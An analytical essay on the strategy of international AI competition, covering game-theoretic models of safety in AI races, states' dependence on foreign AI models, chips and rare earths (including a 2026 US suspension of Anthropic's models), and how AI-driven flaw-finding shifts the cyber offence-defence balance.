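In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the follower would cut its precautions. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.4. The follower would then need a level below 0.2 to win, which would be worth less than the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win. The leader therefore wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster.

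In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a bigger lead or less enmity makes the race safer. With a lead of 0.5, the leader in this example could take every precaution and still win.

The table shows the surprising effect of information on the chance of disaster in two races between two teams. The chances are calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with each team's capability equally likely to fall anywhere in the range shown.

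| Range of capability | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows its own | Teams know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, because it expects to be behind. The winner is then unlikely to have cut safety, since that would require both teams to be weak. If capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. Knowing a rival's progress can therefore raise the danger by revealing a close race. But the second row shows that public knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and weak teams are common.

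Complete ignorance is the safest condition in both rows, but governments can hardly choose it. They already know roughly how good their own country's models are and can test the models that rivals release.

### What rivals should know about each other

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the model to states and replace this assumption with a number *m*, called decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. If a state leads by 0.1 after its precautions have lowered its score, it has a 99% chance of winning when *m* is 50 but only 55% when *m* is 2. When *m* is 2, the outcome depends mostly on luck, so a state gains very little by skipping precautions.

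They find that public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In one of their examples, public information becomes the riskier of the two at *m* = 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Whether governments should be open about their AI capabilities therefore depends on whether small leads are decisive, which is an older question in this debate. If the sceptics are right that they aren't, openness should make the race safer.

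Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States, believing it was far behind, built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows that a mistaken fear of being behind can lead a state to build too many weapons, but it gives little support to the model's predictions, which are about precautions.

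Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study the effect of knowing whether a rival has stopped, which is different from knowing how capable it is. They model two companies, though they think the model may also apply to the United States and China. Each company develops its technology until it decides to stop, and it can't start again. If each sees immediately when the other stops, a company can stop knowing that its rival will notice and, once the technology is dangerous enough, will want to stop too. If they find out slowly enough, both may keep racing until there is a disaster.

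In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels once and can't respond to what a rival does later, so the model leaves out this benefit of information. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that an agreement should let each side see whether the other is pausing while revealing as little as possible about how close the race is. The transparency-security trade-off may make that hard to arrange.

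Quick detection can also delay a stop, because a company that expects to hear promptly when its rival stops may wait for the rival to go first. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at middling levels of trust, better monitoring can first make an early stop impossible to sustain and then, with further improvement, make it possible again. They also find that when trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

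### Leaders and laggards

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) finds that whether the lagging state takes the most risks depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable that state is.

An invented example that uses the same scale for success, defeat and disaster as before shows why. A laggard that waits will lose, which is worth 1 − *e*. If it deploys a poorly tested system, it has a 40% chance each of winning and losing, and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Deploying is worth 0.4 + 0.4(1 − *e*), which is better than waiting if *e* is above one-third. A weaker laggard with the same risk of disaster might have only a 10% chance of winning and a 70% chance of losing, so it would gamble only if *e* were above two-thirds.

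The most dangerous laggard is therefore a hostile one with a real chance of catching up. If it does catch up, it may become more careful, because it no longer has to gamble. Chip controls that leave China far behind may lead its developers to give up on matching the newest American systems, but controls that leave it slightly behind and more hostile could make it less careful.

The case for a large lead is clearer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because only the winner's precautions matter and the leader always wins. In reality, a losing state may also deploy dangerous systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues count the loser's precautions too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, their formula for states that don't know their own capabilities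 implies that precautions can fall by 45%.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. In its model, two states each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. The leader is confident of winning and afraid of catastrophe, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake. If catastrophe looks bad enough, however, both states prefer to pause whatever the other does. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence.

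*Safety Not Guaranteed* argues that safety research can encourage recklessness. If the most powerful version of a system carries a 20% risk of disaster, two rival states might both use a weaker version that carries a 5% risk. If researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 10%, both states might decide it is safe enough to use, which would double the risk each takes. A further cut to 4% would leave them safer than at the start.

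Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about safety research. In its model, AI carries no risk as long as its capability stays below a threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. Faster safety research makes it easier for rivals to agree on a pace because it lets them advance more quickly without danger. The disagreement comes from this threshold. Faster research helps if it can make a given level of AI completely safe, but if it only makes dangerous systems less dangerous, states may offset the improvement by taking more risk.

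The threshold also gives a simple test of whether racing is worthwhile. Suppose racing at full speed would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year, and safety advances at half that speed. If both slowed to the pace of safety, their profits would still grow by 5% a year. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk of disaster is constant once capability passes the threshold, racing forever is worse for both if that risk is above 5% a year. Each might still race because it expects the other to.

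### When restraint becomes stable

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out when two countries can keep to a slower pace. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* to account for accidents, misuse or conflict.

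With *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3, a country can expect the following.

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country stays at baseline | 7 | 5.8 − *c* |
| Country accelerates | 8.2 − *c* | 7 − *c* |

If *c* is below 1.2, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is above 1.2, neither gains by being the first to break an agreement. The general condition for stable restraint is

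*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

The right-hand side is what a country gains from accelerating alone, before counting the danger. Sharing the benefits of AGI more evenly reduces *A* − *B*, which makes restraint easier. Restraint also becomes easier when acceleration is less likely to win the race.

Even a very high *c* doesn't rule out a race. If the rival accelerates, the country bears *c* in full whether or not it accelerates too, so it gains 1.2 by accelerating. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that players will race however large the catastrophe could be.

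That conclusion depends on the assumption that one racer creates as much danger as two. If one racer creates only half as much, a country that holds back saves *c*/2. Once *c* is above 2.4, it does better to hold back even if its rival races. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger. A second racer plausibly does add to the danger of accidents, since two reckless projects have more chances to fail than one.

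A greater danger also makes cooperation easier under RAND's own assumption, because each country needs less confidence that its rival will hold back. In the example, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above 1.2/*c*, which is 60% when *c* is 2 and 20% when *c* is 6. Inspections that would be too weak for a minor danger could therefore be good enough for a grave one, provided both governments agree that it is grave. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes rivals more likely to race, an effect RAND's model leaves out because the two countries choose at the same time.

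In a second version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI while they wait. When *c* = 1, restraint would fail if the game had only one round. With repeated rounds and a 20% chance of AGI arriving in each, restraint is stable as long as its ordinary returns are more than 0.05 higher than those from accelerating alone. If the chance is 80%, they have to be more than 0.8 higher. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain when governments think AGI is close, which is also when supporters of cooperation consider it most urgent.

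### Safety as a competitive asset

A slower pace might bring higher returns because incidents reduce the gains from AI. In the RAND essay *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) therefore treats the ability to limit and withstand incidents as a competitive advantage. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought that some failures are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only one in five companies that already used AI said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents.

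A careful country could therefore overtake one that started earlier. If the early starter gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 40 to incidents, it keeps 60. A country that starts two years later, also gains 100 and loses only 20 keeps 80 a year, so its total gains match the early starter's eight years after the early starter began. The early starter could still win if it gained a decisive advantage during its two-year lead. Jackson's argument is most persuasive if AI's benefits arrive over decades.

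This gives a government a reason to invest in safety without an agreement or knowing what its rival will do. It can train emergency services, limit what AI agents may do in a power grid, and require companies to report failures. These measures are useful even if China does nothing.

But if safety is a competitive asset, a government may prefer to keep its knowledge to itself and let its rival have the accidents. Grieco's formula for relative gains shows when this would be tempting. Suppose that sharing a safety method would prevent an accident that would do 10 units of harm to the rival and 2 to the state itself. Sharing is worth 2 − 8*k* to the state, so it shares only if its sensitivity to the rival's gains, *k*, is below 0.25. If the accident would instead do 8 units of harm to the state, sharing is worth 8 − 2*k*, and the state shares at any *k* below 4. Self-interest therefore justifies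 helping a rival mainly with failures whose harm would spread beyond the rival's borders.

### Uncertain dangers, cheating and delay

Critics can object that slowing down would bring a real loss to avoid a speculative danger. Roussel and colleagues assume that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, partly because surveys of more than 2,700 researchers found that between 38% and 51% put the chance of a very bad outcome at 10% or more. The survey answers are opinions about something that has never happened, and Roussel and colleagues warn of considerable uncertainty.

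The value of winning is also uncertain, because nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Suppose a government thinks that racing would gain it half the value of safely winning. If racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, the government should hold back if the catastrophe would be more than about 3.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the risk is 1%, the catastrophe would have to be more than 50 times as bad. People who count human extinction as a possible outcome may believe a catastrophe would be that bad, while those who expect costly but recoverable accidents may doubt it would be even 3.3 times as bad.

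Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is growing, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable. Such opposition may influence Washington, but the poll is not evidence of what China's leaders believe.

A rival might also sign an agreement and break it. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that pacing is harder to sustain when developers can hide new capabilities until release, because one that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

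The danger of cheating depends on how large a lead the cheater can build. If inspectors would discover a secret project within a month, and a month's progress gives no usable advantage, the honest side can resume work with little loss. But the agreement is too risky if a secret project could produce a decisive weapon in that month. Cheating is less of a problem for cooperation that limits nobody's progress. A country that warns its rival about a dangerous failure and gets nothing in return has given away some information, but it may still have prevented an accident that would have hurt it.

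Some American critics suspect that talk of restraint helps China catch up. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", citing Alibaba's plans to spend more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. This is a fair objection to a pause by one side, but most supporters of cooperation want limits on both.

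The follower could gain from even a mutual pause if it used the time to copy the leader's methods or build more chip factories. The leader can guard against this by agreeing to short pauses and renewing them only if the follower has kept its promises. It can also begin with safety work that doesn't slow either side down. If the follower refuses that work and asks only for limits on the leader's progress, the leader has good reason to suspect its motives.

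## States that depend on AI, chips or materials controlled by others

Most countries have no frontier AI of their own that they could race with or pause. They rent AI from American companies or download it from Chinese ones, and run it on chips that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan. A supplier, or the government that regulates it, can hurt these countries by stopping deliveries, delaying them or asking for something in return.

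The damage from a supply cutoff depends on how long the buyer's stocks last and how soon it can find a substitute. If a country had three months' supply of magnets and needed three years to build its own magnet factory, it would face 33 months of shortage. A country that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years, though they become outdated. Customers can't stockpile access to a model over the internet, so they lose it at once, but they may be able to switch to a somewhat worse model the same day.

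### Weaponized interdependence

The best-known account of this kind of power is *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. The paper explains that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, since new users gain most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. A state with legal authority over a hub can shut others out (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Many scholars had instead expected countries that depend on one another to avoid serious conflict, because both would lose from it.

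One example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, and Iran then had great trouble collecting payment for its oil. To use a hub in these ways, a state needs both a hub within its reach and laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies that run the hub.

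Both effects occur throughout the AI supply chain.

| | What a government can cut off | What it can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Sales of advanced chips, including chips made abroad with its technology | Who wants the chips and why |
| Cloud computing | Accounts and rented computing power | Data that its companies store for foreign customers, if it can legally demand the data |
| Model access | Use of the model, with immediate effect | What customers ask the model and which files they give it |
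| Critical minerals | Exports of refined metals and magnets | Which foreign factories need them, and for which products |

Governments and companies have already used several of these powers. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions. It restored services days later, after Nayara went to court. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that Chinese officials were asking companies that wanted rare earths for production details and customer lists. Under the American chip rule of November 2026, suppliers must also ask whether foreign data centres have Chinese customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

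Relying on another country's AI models may reveal more to that country than relying on its chips or materials. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. A foreign electric utility that used Fable to look for flaws in its own software could leave a record of those flaws on an American company's servers.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about two models it had just released. Mythos 5 was for selected organisations, which used it to find flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was a public version with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including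 its own foreign employees in the United States. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government was worried about a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards). CNN reported that the warning came from Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic complied with the directive, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

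Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets his department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, because the order also covered Canadians and Germans.

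It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that users receive the model's answers but never see its weights or code. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls. Commerce could argue that access gives away the technology because rivals can distil a model from its answers. But its rules let companies give foreigners in the United States a program's executable code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

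An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). In Farrell and Newman's terms, Washington clearly had jurisdiction over the hub but may have lacked the legal basis to close it. This legal doubt made no difference to foreign customers, because Anthropic obeyed the order the same day and a court would take much longer to rule.

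Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The controls remained for everyone else, and for Fable (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The Financial Times, relayed in *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*, said that Anthropic had first committed to finding and addressing security risks in Fable.

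There is no sign that Washington wanted a concession from its allies, but the episode showed them that it could cut off their access within hours and without warning. American customers lost access too, so the order did harm at home and was hard to keep in place. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a future cut-off could spare Americans, and Washington could then keep it in place for much longer.

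### Allies ask for access

Some of the organisations that lost Mythos were using it for defence. Before the order, Anthropic had given it to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health, communications, power and water, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Al Carns, a British MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, said British companies had been testing the suspended model and hospitals had been piloting it.

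The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for European affairs, went further, saying that Europe must not remain an open market for technology that others design, finance and control, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*.

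Three days after the order, the leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, met in France and discussed giving "trusted partners", either countries or companies, the most advanced American models to build better cyber defences. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, argued that American and European financial systems are interconnected, so both sides benefit if Europeans can use the best models safely (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). This is a good argument for sharing defensive tools, since a flaw in a European bank can cost an American bank money. It is a weaker argument for sharing all of a model's capabilities, because the same model could help a European government, or someone who steals its login, to carry out attacks.

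The Commission had been negotiating with Anthropic since late May, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that neither ENISA nor Britain's AISI had it, although AISI had been among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos. A British government source quoted in ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026) said national security officials were worried this might be a sign of what was to come.

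ENISA did have an alternative, because OpenAI had already given the agency its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Competition between American developers therefore protects a foreign government against one company's refusal, but not against an order from Washington. In June the White House had also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners first. The Commerce Department can still withdraw foreign access when it sees fit (Ya Libnan, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026).

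### Rare earths against chips

The United States also depends on its main rival, China, for rare earths. These 17 metals are fairly common in the ground but difficult and dirty to separate from one another. Several of them go into the powerful magnets in electric motors, hard disks and guided missiles. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 China refined about 91% of the rare earths used in magnets and made about 94% of the magnets.

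On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. In May, Ford closed a car factory in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets. The United States responded to China by restricting sales of chip-design software to the country, then dropped the restriction in July after the two governments agreed to resume mineral shipments. The United States also said it would let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export controls, to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the H20 decision as part of the deal over magnets.

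The dispute soon resumed. In late September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On 9 October China announced that foreign-made goods could need its approval if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. It would review case by case any exports for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. The United States had long claimed similar control over chips made abroad with American technology. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, but he and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October.

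| | Suspended or reduced | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | The ownership rule and port fees on Chinese ships, for a year; half of a 20% tariff linked to the drug fentanyl | Controls on its most advanced chips and chipmaking tools |
| China | The October controls, for a year; its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until November 2026 | The April licence requirement, though the White House said China would issue broader licences |

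Each government mostly gave up measures it had introduced recently and kept its older ones. China used its minerals to get a new American restriction reversed, but the truce did not give it access to the best chips. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the revenue. The published terms of the truce did not include this, so it is hard to say whether rare earths influenced the decision.

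A magnet shortage can stop a factory within weeks, while a chip shortage slows down a country's AI over years, so China has the advantage in a short confrontation. The United States may be better placed in a long one, because countries other than China can build mines and refineries with enough money. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns a rare-earth mine in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The most advanced chips are harder to replace, because only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, has managed to sell the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print them.

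### What middle powers can do

Countries such as Britain, France and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are rich enough to reduce their dependence but too small to produce everything themselves. One step is to buy their own computers. In 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. No foreign cloud company can cut off Britain's access to it. But Britain will need Nvidia again when those chips are out of date, and owning the computer does not give it a frontier model to run.

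Owning chips would protect a state less if the seller could switch them off remotely. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had such a feature, and Nvidia denied that it did.

Several countries could build more together. Gitta Kutyniok, a mathematician in Munich, wants an "Airbus moment" for AI, with joint European investment in models, chip design and efficient computing. The European Commission plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Airbus, which delivered its first airliner in 1974, did overtake Boeing in annual deliveries, but not until 2003. Jonas Geiping, an AI researcher in Tübingen, said in a statement published by the Science Media Center that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity, and that the French developer Mistral has fallen far behind. The partners would also have to agree on who gets the data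 centres and who may use them in a crisis.

Open-weight models are much cheaper, and once a government has downloaded one, nobody can take it back. But they trail the best closed models by some months, so a government that relies on them to check its software may miss flaws that an attacker with a newer model can find. Most of the best ones are also Chinese. Matthias Hein, in Tübingen, warned against counting on companies to keep publishing open-weight models.

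An open model can still be valuable as a reserve. Suppose a country gets benefits worth 100 a year from a foreign frontier model, and could spend 5 a year to keep an open model ready that would provide 80. In a year-long cut-off, it would lose 20 instead of 100. Keeping the reserve is worthwhile if the chance of such a cut-off in a given year is above 5/80, or about 6%. The reserve also reduces what the supplier can demand, since the country has much less to lose by refusing.

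Other governments try to become a supplier's favoured customer. The Emirati company G42 removed Chinese equipment from its data centres before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In June 2026, while the restrictions on Anthropic's models were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and AI hardware. A country that does this gives up some freedom to deal with other suppliers and may still lose access.

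Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Mythos. He proposes that Europe secure access by contract, in exchange for investment in data centres, and back the contracts with credible threats over trade. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the US government. That government would have to promise access itself, but it cannot easily commit itself to keeping such a promise, so Röttger is right that a contract needs to be backed by a threat.

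In theory, the Netherlands could respond to a cut-off by threatening to withhold ASML's most advanced machines from American customers or TSMC. It already bars ASML from selling them to China, largely at America's request. But withholding them from TSMC would hurt Europe, which buys the chips TSMC makes with them. The United States could also retaliate quickly, because ASML makes the machines' light sources in San Diego. The threat is therefore more useful for deterring a long cut-off than for ending a short one.

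A government can have authority over a chipmaker's headquarters while another country controls a production step that the company cannot quickly replace. In September 2025 the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Guangdong, which packages most of its chips. Carmakers around the world began to run short of chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

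### Suppliers that lose their customers

A supplier that cuts off its customers gives them a reason to leave. At the G7 summit, Emmanuel Macron said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The supplier can lose far more from customers leaving than from the cutoff itself. If a company sells foreigners 10 units of service a year, it loses about 0.6 units of sales during a three-week suspension. If a fifth of those customers then stay away for five years, it loses another 10 units.

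Japan's experience with rare earths supports Macron's position, but only over a long period. After China held back shipments during a 2010 dispute, Japan financed the Australian producer Lynas and cut China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. Fifteen years after the dispute, Japan still depended on China for most of its supply.

The prospect of lost sales also restrains a company more than it does a government. Anthropic loses the revenue, while officials who fear an attack on American networks may be willing to accept that loss. The US government can still cut off a customer who leaves one American developer for another. Macron's objection is therefore good reason to doubt that a supplier can keep threatening its customers for decades, but the fear of losing sales would not prevent a cut-off during a crisis.

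### What dependence does to safety cooperation

A state that relies on foreign models has a strong interest in their safety, because it would suffer from their failures and can't correct them itself. It can also help developers by testing their models for dangerous flaws. AISI, for example, helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Since the dependent state has no frontier project, it gains little competitive advantage from what it learns, so the leading state should find it easier to work with than a rival. But the leading state decides whether the testing continues, and having skilled testers did not get Britain access to Mythos 5.1.

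Dependent states may begin to distrust safety rules. In June, Washington cited a weakness in a model's safeguards as its reason for cutting off access to it worldwide. A foreign government that fears a repeat may resist any agreement that lets the supplier alone decide when a model is too dangerous to share. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the UAE, wants partners to help set such controls so that everyone applies similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The June order could also discourage openness within the industry, since a company that reports a flaw in a partner's model now knows the government may shut the model down in response. By October the Trump administration had a new framework for releasing models but had not published it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear whether the framework ruled out sharing models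 with foreign governments.

The United States and China could use their dependence on each other to help enforce an AI safety agreement. If one side broke a promise to test its models, the other could hold back chips or magnets, which is much less dangerous than sabotaging a data centre. The threat would work only while both still needed each other's supplies, and both are spending heavily to become self-sufficient. Each would also have to trust the other not to use the same threat in disputes over tariffs or Taiwan.

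## Whether an AI lead gives a usable advantage in cyber and conventional war

To use a lead in AI against a rival's networks or army, a state has to overcome the rival's defences, whereas China can hurt an American carmaker just by withholding magnets the carmaker needs. How hard those defences are to overcome depends on the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker has to spend $3 billion to overcome defences that cost $1 billion, the ratio is 3, which favours the defender.

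Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, extend the idea to cyberattacks. They argue that each kind of conflict has its own balance, which can change as both sides spend more. For example, France fortified only part of its eastern border before the Second World War, and Germany went around the fortified part. With twice the resources on both sides, France could have covered the gap, and the attack would probably have been much harder.

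### Why finding flaws helps both sides

Intruders and owners can both use AI to look for flaws in a program. Garfinkel and Dafoe model this as a search. A program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw that both sides find counts as closed, so the attacker can expect to be left with

S = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose the program has 100 flaws and both sides have equally good tools. The middle column of the table follows the formula. The last column changes one assumption: the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them.

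| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use if the defender repairs all it finds | Flaws the attacker can use if the defender repairs half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

Better tools for finding software flaws help the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once the defender finds and repairs nearly all of them, there is little left to exploit. But if the defender repairs no more than half of the flaws it finds, better tools never start to favour defence.

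The value of a lead also depends on how good the defender's tools are. If the defender finds and repairs 25 of 100 flaws, an attacker with equal tools can use about 19 of the 25 it finds, and an attacker that finds twice as many can use about 38. If the defender finds and repairs 95, no attacker can use more than 5, however good its model.

In the model, nobody adds new flaws during the search, although real companies add some with almost every update. The two sides' discoveries are also independent, whereas two similar AI systems may well find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation "ambiguous" for reasons like these.

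They also count everyone who wants to repair a program as its defender. For Windows, that includes security researchers worldwide, so a government that keeps a Windows flaw secret is competing with all of them. State B's railway software may have no defenders except the railway and its supplier. Specialised systems can therefore stay vulnerable for longer than common ones, though an attacker may find it harder to get a copy to study.

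### Repairs, old systems and early access

Many organisations are slow to fix security flaws. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found energy companies and other critical industries still running old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028.

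An attacker doesn't need the best AI model to exploit a well-known flaw. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes several incidents since September 2026 in which attackers used autonomous tools to break into organisations and disrupt their work. They exploited simple weaknesses that had built up over years of neglect, and some tools of this kind are free to download. Old systems therefore expose a country to criminals and weaker states as well as to the leader in AI.

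Having the best model first should matter most for finding new flaws. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing along with Claude Mythos Preview. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes the project as a cybersecurity testing alliance with other companies, including rival AI laboratories. Such early access is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar model.

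Suppose a new model lets each side independently find 60 of a program's 100 flaws. Without a head start, the defender repairs half of the 60 it finds in time, leaving the attacker with 42 it can use. If a head start lets the defender repair nine-tenths of them, the attacker can use about 28. Defenders have reported large advances in finding flaws with recent models, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, but the number of flaws found is a poor guide to how much safer anyone is, because owners still have to install the repairs.

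A fix to widely used software also protects a rival that installs it, so early access for one country's companies can make other countries safer too. But a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 demonstrated on Firefox. The British government forecast in 2025 that the already short time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks would shrink further, Tech Monitor reported.

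The government of the country that gets the model first may also keep some flaws secret for its own use. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. A rival can't easily tell whether a government is using its early access only for defence.

### What the test networks show

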